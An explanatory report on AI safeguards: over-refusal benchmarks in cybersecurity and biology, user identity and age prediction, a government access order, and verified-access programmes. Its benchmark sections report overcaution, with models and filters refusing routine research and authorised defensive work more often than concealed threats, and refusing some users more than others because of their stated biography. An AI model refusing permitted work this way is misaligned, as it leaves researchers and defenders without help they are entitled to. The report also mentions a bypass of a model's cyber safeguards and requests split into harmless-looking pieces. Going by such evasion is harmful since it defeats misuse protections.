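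Every conversation in the benchmark also ended after one answer, so the results don't cover follow-up questions or clarifications. All 20 models are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are better evidence of how models can fail than of how today's products behave.

### Adding an innocent reason to a cyber request

In November 2026, Saebo and colleagues tested five newer models using 50 software flaws. They put one of four innocent explanations, such as coursework, before the same cybersecurity tasks. Three of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, behaved much as they did without an explanation.

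The other two models changed in unhelpful ways. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation, but between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, so an honest security worker who explained the job would have got less help. The classifier behind nearly all of its refusals may have reacted to the added talk of security testing. Each model attempted each task only once per explanation, so the smaller differences may be noise.

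The safeguards were also poorly matched to the danger of the requested action. Across the full benchmark, Opus 4.8 refused 93% of requests for the less dangerous proofs of concept but only 76% for the more dangerous ones.

### Routine biology and concealed threats

In biology, the danger may be in a file the user attaches. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice this. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks, which resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard. One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, similar to antivenom work. One red-team task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent can discover that it is a toxin only by analysing the attached sequence.

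The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use files and tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate research more often than the concealed threats.

Most refusals came from the provider's filters, which often acted before the model had examined any files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", and the experts had kept obvious warning signs out of the red-team prompts. A filter that reads only the prompt would therefore probably block more of the routine tasks than of the red-team tasks.

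Wintermute and colleagues also found that combinations with high refusal rates on one kind of task had high rates on the other (a correlation of 0.91), which they attribute to surface wording. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because it would also appear if some companies set stricter thresholds than others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* suggests instead that overcautious models mostly refuse questions close to dangerous knowledge.

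The two groups of biology tasks also aren't matched one to one, so they can differ in difficulty and subject as well as in danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using 47 protein-design tasks in three versions that differ mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. The table shows how often five of the 19 models tested refused.

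| Model | Human protein | Serious pathogen | Most controlled | Rise from first to last, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most but barely distinguished between the targets, while Grok 4.20 distinguished between them best. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused work on human proteins more than twice as often as Opus 4.5 did. Opus 4.5 already refused 100% of requests involving the most controlled targets, so that rate couldn't rise.

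When the prompt names the dangerous target, many models refuse more often as the risk rises, but it is less clear whether they should. Weidener and colleagues give models credit for refusing to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, while Wintermute and colleagues treat very similar work on cobra toxin as legitimate research. Refusing such a request would improve a model's score on the first benchmark but count as excessive caution on the second.

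### Judging a task and doing it

Wintermute and colleagues also presented each task with a notice that it might or might not raise a biosecurity concern, and asked the agent to accept or refuse and give a reason. With this notice, the agent already knows what to look for, whereas an agent that is only doing the task has to notice the hazard while concentrating on something else.

GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of red-team tasks when judging them, compared with 13% when doing them. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because a refusal counted as correct in the judging version only if the agent also gave a suitable reason. But the filters blocked so many tasks that the models themselves made few of these decisions.

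When asked to judge tasks, GPT-5.5 was also more likely to treat honest work as suspicious. In one harness, the model refused 20% of routine tasks and the filter blocked another 40%. Asking for a judgement before every task could catch more hidden threats but also turn away more researchers, unless the model became better at telling the two apart.

Grok 4.6's results suggest that a model can refuse dangerous tasks and still help with routine ones. LatchBio, a company that helped build the benchmark, found that Grok 4.6 refused more than half of the red-team tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones in every harness tested. Nearly all of the refusals came from the model's own reasoning. For instance, it helped with neutralising toxins but declined to redesign them. It recognised some dangerous sequences even when the task disguised them. But up to half of the hidden threats could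 still have got through.

Claude Fable 5.1 did much worse for researchers. When LatchBio tested it in September, it refused nearly all of the biosecurity tasks. Most of the refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that a classifier blocked the requests. It also refused some ordinary analysis of the human genome, but it never refused work on zebrafish or mice. On one set of biology tasks outside biosecurity, it refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% in a harness called Pi, so the refusal rate in one harness is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

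## Identity that is claimed, guessed or set by law

If an AI company knew who was asking, its model could help a licensed laboratory with work it would refuse to do for a stranger. Companies usually have only what users say about themselves and what they can infer from how people use an account. The law also sometimes requires companies to treat a group such as foreign nationals differently, without giving them a way to tell who belongs to it.

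### What a claimed job can change

Suppose a user writes "I am a nurse" and asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The model can use the claim to decide which details to include. A nurse may want doses by body weight and adjustments for liver disease, while a parent with a sick child may mostly need to know when to call a doctor. A false claim would do little harm, because the leaflet in the packet gives the maximum dose.

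If the same user asks which poisons a post-mortem would miss, the claim to be a nurse shouldn't help even if it is true, because being a nurse doesn't explain why they would ask. A forensic toxicologist would have a better reason. But anyone can claim to be a toxicologist, and the possible harm is now too serious for the AI to rely on an unchecked claim.

The claim "I am authorised to test this system" is harder to judge because it depends on somebody else's consent. Permission comes from the system's owner and usually covers particular machines for a limited time, so a genuine security professional may not have it. The model can't ask the owner, but it can still help in ways that would do little damage if the claim were false, such as drafting an agreement that sets the limits of the test or suggesting repairs. Attackers also make this claim, as when the operators of GTG-1002, the espionage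 campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, posed as legitimate security testers.

### When claiming authorisation backfires

Honest security workers may get less help if they mention their authorisation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from someone doing permitted work. Three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including vague answers without usable detail.

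The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the "blue team" (the defenders), and 11.6% for other prompts. Among prompts that also used attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", the rate was 50.0% with a claim of authorisation and 28.7% without one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that people often use false claims of authorisation in jailbreaks.

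A third possibility is that students mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request already looked suspicious. To test this, the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts and resubmitted them, and the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because retesting only the refusals can lower the rate but never raise it, and a model whose answers vary might have answered some of them on a second try with the claim still there. The published rates also imply that only about 6% of the prompts, or roughly 140, contained a claim, so the drop represents about 11 prompts. Finally, the researchers found the claims by searching for words such as "authorized" and "training", which also appear in ordinary technical text.

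The claim of authorisation probably mattered less than the rest of the prompt. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A program given a numerical summary of the whole prompt scored 0.83, while one given only whether the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57. Refusals also varied greatly by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

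In Saebo and colleagues' test of five newer models, an innocent explanation barely changed the responses of three models and shifted those of the other two in opposite directions. The explanations included coursework, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of authorisation.

A model may be right to become warier after a claim of authorisation. In the competition, only about 6% of honest defenders mentioned their authorisation. If 30% of attackers did so (an invented figure), the claim would multiply the odds of misuse by five under Bayes' rule. But attackers who noticed this would stop making the claim, and the extra suspicion would then fall only on honest people. None of the competition prompts came from attackers, so they can't be used to estimate how often attackers make the claim.

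Campbell and colleagues are especially worried about AI agents that defend computer systems. A company would naturally write in such an agent's instructions that it has permission to analyse threats. If that sentence triggers refusals, the agent may be unable to rephrase the request as a person would, and could leave a system exposed. The researchers didn't test this. They argue that authorisation in real security work is explicit and auditable, so models should be able to take it into account. However, a model can't check a claim of permission in a prompt without evidence from outside the conversation.

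### Guessing whether a user is under 18

A company can also guess a fact about the user instead of accepting a claim. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. The estimate can override the date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change, so ChatGPT may switch an adult to teen mode after months of ordinary use.

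OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes what that mode has involved since August. It steers students towards working through their homework step by step, and parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive some safety notifications. It also reduces several kinds of content:

- graphic violence
- risky viral challenges
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
- material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting

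ChatGPT might therefore accept a request for violent role play from one account and refuse the same request from another, whatever the users' reasons.

When a new estimate moves an adult into teen mode, OpenAI emails the user an invitation to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or ID. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Verification isn't available on every account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults in teen mode saw the check as an invasion of privacy. Unless they shared a selfie or ID, they had to accept a teenager's restrictions.

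OpenAI says in its explanations of the system that it isn't perfect, but gives no error rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal figure that the technology at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The figure dates from March 2026 or earlier and doesn't measure how often the system mistakes adults for minors.

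Guessing users' ages works better than guessing whether they are malicious, because minors are much more common than dangerous users. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion users, 100 million of them teenagers, and its system correctly flags 88% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 2% of the adults (the 2% is invented). It would flag 88 million teenagers and 18 million adults, so about five in six flagged accounts would belong to teenagers. A filter for dangerous users would mostly flag honest people. Mistakes about age also do less harm, since a wrongly flagged adult loses access to some kinds of content and can usually get it back.

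### A test with accounts that seemed to belong to teenagers

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers on accounts registered to adults. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to teen mode. The testers then said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts remained classified as adult.

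OpenAI disputes the institute's conclusions. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's reply that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. OpenAI says users get some added protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in teen mode. A one-week test therefore can't show that the system would never have reclassified the accounts. The testers' hours and habits may also have resembled an adult's, giving the system conflicting evidence. But two weeks is a long delay for a child who has already stated their age.

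One sentence may not be enough to reclassify an account, because the user could be joking, writing fiction, or asking on behalf of a child. But a claim that adds restrictions deserves more trust than one that removes them, because few adults would claim to be 13 if it meant losing access to content. OpenAI already makes this distinction at sign-up. It accepts a stated age under 18 and applies the protections, but it may later override a stated adult age. Several unprompted statements in a chat that the user is under 18 seem to justify at least the full protections while the system decides, especially as OpenAI's January policy was to default to a safer experience when unsure.

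Testing also found gaps in teen mode once it was on. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or to engage in sexual role play. But among the prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 33% of replies before the August launch and 23% afterwards. OpenAI says that, in its own larger-scale data, users under 18 received more hotline information over the period. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* also reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert to parents. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours, but Fowler says some failures came well after that.

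### Refusals that change with a biography

OpenAI deliberately treats users differently based on their predicted age, and tells them when a new estimate moves them into teen mode. A model may also treat users differently without anyone intending or noticing it. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) studied this in GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers began each conversation with a short biography, followed by a sensitive request. The biographies varied in politics, age, gender, ethnicity or favourite American football team, and the researchers collected more than 225,000 responses.

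Politics had a large effect on political requests. The model was much more likely to refuse to argue for a position that the user would probably dislike:

| User's stated politics | Conservative-leaning requests refused | Liberal-leaning requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 68% |
| Liberal | 76% | 40% |

When users requested prohibited information, such as how to do something illegal, the model refused younger users more often than older ones, women more often than men, and Asian-American users more often than other groups. Users' stated politics had no clear effect on these refusals. Fans of football teams with more Republican supporters tended to get a pattern of refusals closer to that of declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42), and Los Angeles Chargers fans were refused more often across all types of request.

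The political results are more reliable than the demographic ones. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each group, and they differed in more than the intended trait. Only the biographies of women mentioned gender, and those of Asian-American and Latino users always named the country their family came from. When the researchers compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for prohibited information differed significantly between the sets, so some of the apparent effects of age, gender or ethnicity may have come from other details. The researchers also kept only requests that the model refused for some biographies and answered for others, which makes differences easier to find but exaggerates how often they would affect ordinary users.

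GPT-3.5 is old, so its results are a poor guide to current chatbots. A newer experiment by Holmov and colleagues is more reassuring about gender, since changing the user's estimated gender affected refusals no more than a random change did. But it tested only one small model and openly harmful requests, whereas Li and colleagues used borderline ones.

Li and colleagues worried that memory would make this kind of bias more important, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has a biography of the user even if nobody wrote one. The biography can help a model understand a request, but it also gives the model many facts unrelated to danger, such as the user's favourite football team. Even a trait that is linked to misuse may be a poor reason to refuse, because misuse is so rare that nearly everyone with the trait would still be honest.

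### A rule about nationality that nobody could apply

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

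The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to the Amazon researchers' report of a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In its first statement, the company argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

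The order covered a French engineer in California but not an American in Paris, so even a perfect location check would have wrongly admitted the first and blocked the second. Asking users their nationality would have relied on honest answers. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' products or cloud services such as Amazon's and Google's, so Anthropic may have no direct contact with them.

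Anthropic also could not have relied on a good guess at users' nationality, as OpenAI does with age. Age prediction can be useful even if it makes millions of mistakes, but this order covered "any foreign national". If a million foreign nationals had tried to use the models and a system had identified 99% of them, 10,000 would still have had forbidden access. The only reliable way to exclude every foreign national at once was to exclude everyone.

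Restricting access by nationality was also an imprecise way to deal with the reported flaw. Export controls are meant to keep valuable technology from foreign rivals, and a foreign intelligence service might have made good use of a way past the safeguards. But the same technique would have worked for an American criminal, and a foreign service might have gained access through an American's account. The new classifier that Anthropic trained during the suspension blocked the technique regardless of who used it.

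On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Anthropic didn't name. A list of approved organisations is much easier to apply than a rule about every user's nationality, because the company can check each organisation before giving it access.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day, Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5, which users had lost for nearly three weeks because of a distinction that Anthropic couldn't make. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government's decision followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

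Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality. Anthropic was already preparing identity checks for other purposes. The trade news site PPC Land reported that on 8 June, four days before the order, the company published a privacy policy covering biometric identity verification. The policy took effect on 8 July, too late for this order, and applied only to consumer accounts. Identity checks also don't always establish nationality. Persona, for example, accepts a driving licence to confirm a ChatGPT user's age, but foreign residents can hold one.

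## Verified identity and trusted access programmes

In a trusted access programme, a company vets each person or organisation before the conversation starts, then relaxes some of the safeguards on the accounts it approves. The list of US organisations that regained Mythos 5 in June was based on the same approach.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Like the Fable and Mythos models before them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted customers can use Mythos, and its safeguards depend on what Anthropic has approved each customer to do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level abilities more widely.

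Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform almost identically outside the restricted subjects. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

Anthropic published Mythos's cybersecurity and protein design scores next to those of Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos scored 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus. On designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus scored 82.6%. If the protein test is a fair guide, a protein designer who could use Opus without safeguards would already have most of what Mythos offers, and relaxing the safeguards would matter more than getting the stronger model.

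Because approval changes only the safeguards, Anthropic can give customers different permissions without training a separate model for each. But anyone who gets into an approved account has the same permissions as its owner.

### Applying for Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments, which can include attacking a system with its owner's permission. An individual can apply only for Blue, and the process runs roughly as follows:

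1. The applicant takes out an eligible paid plan, turns on a setting called Advanced Account Security, and registers a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. OpenAI won't start the identity check until they have finished this step.
2. They prove who they are. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's real identity. Persona, the company that also checks ages for ChatGPT, carries these out. OpenAI considers other signals too, such as the health of the applicant's device, and turns down anyone under 18.
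3. They describe their work. OpenAI may ask about their organisation, its security skills and the defensive tasks they have in mind.
4. OpenAI decides. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.
5. The approved user switches Daybreak on when they need it.

Companies follow a separate process in which an administrator applies once for the whole organisation, then chooses which employees and software projects get access. The organisation can use Daybreak only for internal work and may not pass access on to customers.

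These checks establish who the applicant is and what they generally do, but not whether they have permission for a particular test, because OpenAI approves the applicant before anyone has named a target. Its terms require users to work only on systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test, but OpenAI largely has to trust that they do. Verified users do have more to lose by lying, since OpenAI knows their name.

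An individual can lose access to Daybreak by turning off Advanced Account Security or removing their only qualifying key. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account, but to regain access they must correct the settings, verify their identity again and pass another review. People can also lose access through no fault of their own. After finding a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue. It apologised for the error and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them.

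### What Blue and Red unlock

Approval alone changes nothing. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the switch for reduced refusals is off by default, so an approved user's everyday requests stay under the standard safeguards. What happens after the user turns it on depends on the tier and the model:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
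| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Most Blue users don't get the large improvement GPT-6 Astra showed with Daybreak Blue in OpenAI's tests. Under the current terms, Astra keeps its standard safeguards for anyone outside an organisation with Red approval. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users, and suggests GPT-6 Sol or Luna in the meantime. Individuals generally can't get Red, so independent researchers have to do their sensitive work on less advanced models.

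Even Red users get some refusals. The system may block a request that seems offensive, abusive or too ambiguous, and the model may also decline. Daybreak therefore changes how strictly OpenAI judges a request, but OpenAI still considers the requested action and signs of bad intent.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have one level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

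| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
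| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

Anthropic asks for much more from applicants to Red Team Access. A company's own testing team must name its leader and show that the company has a serious security programme, such as by holding a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or published research. An outside testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of public evidence, such as recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue of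 software flaws.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is sensible by the earlier reasoning about Bayes' rule. Almost anyone can write an impressive profile, but an impostor would struggle to invent a public credit for finding a flaw, which an experienced tester can easily show.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, the mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. A verified tester who announced a plan to blackmail a client should still get a refusal.

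Neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tier. Anthropic's terms are better for independent researchers in one respect, because Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model for cybersecurity, while Daybreak Blue keeps GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards in place.

A cyber approval doesn't relax Anthropic's biology safeguards, so scientists need the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development, which left researchers with Opus models while Anthropic worked with the US government on an access scheme. By September, Anthropic had established the scheme but expected to open enrolment soon. With Mythos 5.2, released in November, life scientists can apply.

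OpenAI's requirements for biology access combine identity with purpose. *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The last requirement makes a false purpose harder to invent. A laboratory that studies crop diseases, for example, would have to explain why it wanted help growing a human respiratory virus. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

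### Rules borrowed from banks

These programmes resemble the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes similar rules for companies that supply computing power. According to the paper, US law requires financial institutions to identify customers, assess risks, examine higher-risk customers more closely and find the beneficial owners, the people who actually control a company. Anthropic's extra questions for offensive security teams correspond to the closer examination, and the ban on passing access to outsiders addresses the problem of hidden owners.

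Banks have also found that customers evade the rules by "structuring", or splitting a large transaction into smaller ones below a known threshold. An AI user can similarly divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests, and a passport check wouldn't reveal this.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, apply the banking model to AI tools for biology. They argue that filters based on content suit biology badly, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do and a novel threat may resemble nothing on a list. Their plan has three tiers, which in this case are successive checks on the same user:

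- Research institutions vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them.
- Software compares the tool's output with known dangerous sequences and estimates its biological function.
- The company watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the research the user has declared.

A university is well placed to vouch for scientists because it knows whether they work there, who supervises them and roughly what they study. An AI company would struggle to find this out. The university knows less about why a scientist wants a particular result.

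The second check also depends on recognising danger in a sequence, so it shares the weakness that Feldman and colleagues find in current filters. It may catch familiar threats, but the other two checks have to catch new ones.

Feldman and colleagues say companies could adopt the plan immediately through existing institutions, without new laws. But if participation is voluntary, a rejected user can look for a company that doesn't ask for verification.

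Under a 2025 proposal called differential access, developers would deliberately give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, for instance by letting vetted open-source programmers use a new flaw-finding tool before its wider release. Developers would encourage everyone to use weak capabilities, choose and check the users of stronger ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few users. Access would also depend on how securely a defender could handle the tool and how many other people its work protects, so a maker of widely used software would rank well above a small shop.

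The main argument for differential access is that refusing everyone doesn't keep a capability from attackers for long. Attackers may steal a model, build their own or wait for a downloadable one to catch up, and meanwhile defenders lose time they could have spent on repairs. This argument is strongest for flaws that someone can fix. It is weaker in biology, where a warning about a dangerous virus may not lead quickly to a vaccine.

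Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations an early model called Claude Mythos Preview, applied much the same idea. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that it began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. These figures count only admitted organisations, so they don't show what share of applicants a verification programme accepts.

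Smaller organisations could benefit without using the model themselves. In one version of differential access, a tightly controlled operator runs simulated attacks for other organisations and tells them what it finds. Similarly, Anthropic now lets a verified security firm apply to use Claude for its clients, provided that the firm's own staff operate the model and the clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

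### A lock inside a downloadable model

All these schemes work only if the company runs the model on computers it controls or supervises. Once people have downloaded a model, no one can check their ID each time they use it.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose building the access control into the model itself. Earlier researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, but a small number of examples could bring out the hidden abilities without it. In the new method, the key is a set of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Until someone applies the key, the model lacks the restricted ability but otherwise works normally.

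A model that has already finished training would stop working if someone shuffled its weights, so El Feghali and colleagues train both arrangements from the start:

1. They train the two arrangements on the same public text. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, which forces the public one to rely on the other 95%.
2. They freeze that 95% and train the movable weights on the restricted material, in the keyed arrangement.

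In the second stage, training tries to minimise

L = L(private) + β × D(public).

L(private) measures the keyed model's errors on the restricted material, so reducing it trains the keyed model on that material. D(public) measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were before, and β sets how heavily that drift counts. Penalising the drift keeps the public model as it was.

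The separation worked in small tests. A model with 650 million weights learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while the public one didn't improve at Spanish or get worse at English. A model with 180 million weights memorised 400 invented biographies but could recall none of them without the key. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the public model on half of the biographies. It learned those but revealed nothing about the other half. Accuracy also stayed near zero until an attacker had more than 90% of the key.

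The biographies make leaks easy to detect, but they are a poor substitute for a dangerous skill, because knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help a model predict another's, while training it on some virology may improve its virology in general. The attacker's model also learned whatever the attacker taught it, as any downloadable model can. So the lock might hide a developer's restricted knowledge but not stop people from adding similar knowledge themselves.

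El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and a few kinds of attack. They offer no mathematical proof of security, and the training leaves traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves.

Keeping the key secret could be harder than protecting the model. For a model with 100 billion weights, the key would take up about 266 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A company could easily send it to approved users, but any of them could post it online. A company can close a misused account, but it can't recall a key that works on copies of the model people have already downloaded.

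### Stolen, shared and bought accounts

An impostor can get around the identity check by taking over a verified user's account, so OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware-backed passkey. Biometric Update reported that the rule would start on 1 September 2026, but OpenAI now lists 1 October as the deadline for existing users.

The passkey is a secret number stored on the physical security key. When the user signs in, OpenAI's website sends a random challenge, and the device uses the secret to produce a matching signature. The secret never leaves the device, and the signature works only for the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything that a thief could reuse. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because OpenAI wants a passkey that nobody can copy to another device.

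As identity checks improve, stolen accounts make up a larger share of the remaining risk. In the earlier example, a credential that was hard to fake lowered the chance of misuse from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000,000. Suppose now that one approved account in 100,000 has been stolen by someone who means harm. The chance of misuse rises back to about one in 100,000, and the vetting has reduced the risk by almost nothing.

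The passkey protects only the login, so it doesn't help if an attacker takes control of a device after the owner has signed in, or if the owner lends it to someone. The switch for reduced refusals doesn't help much either, since an attacker in the account may be able to turn it on.

Software usually connects to a model with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace these keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for about three and a half days on average. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys.

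Both companies forbid customers to share or resell access. Anthropic also enforces the limits on the number of users in its two higher tiers. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra users. New users must belong to the team named in the application.

Someone could also buy an organisation that already looks legitimate. Anthropic expects a small testing firm without stronger proof to have existed for at least a year. This excludes new companies, but an older company under a new owner could still qualify unless Anthropic noticed the change.

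### Verified people who do harm

Even if every account stays with its owner, some owners may misuse theirs. When a company approves an organisation, it also relies on that organisation to choose its users well. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 (an invented figure) would misuse the access. The chance of including at least one such person would be 0.25% for a team of 25, 0.75% for a team of 75, and nearly 10% for a group of 1,000. This is a good reason to cap the number of users in the most dangerous tiers, and to require background checks for them, as Anthropic does.

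Employment is also weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described about 35 concerning biology efforts in 30 days, and some of its case studies involved working scientists. Anthropic couldn't be certain that anyone involved meant harm. We can't calculate a rate of misuse without knowing how many scientists used Claude for similar work that month.

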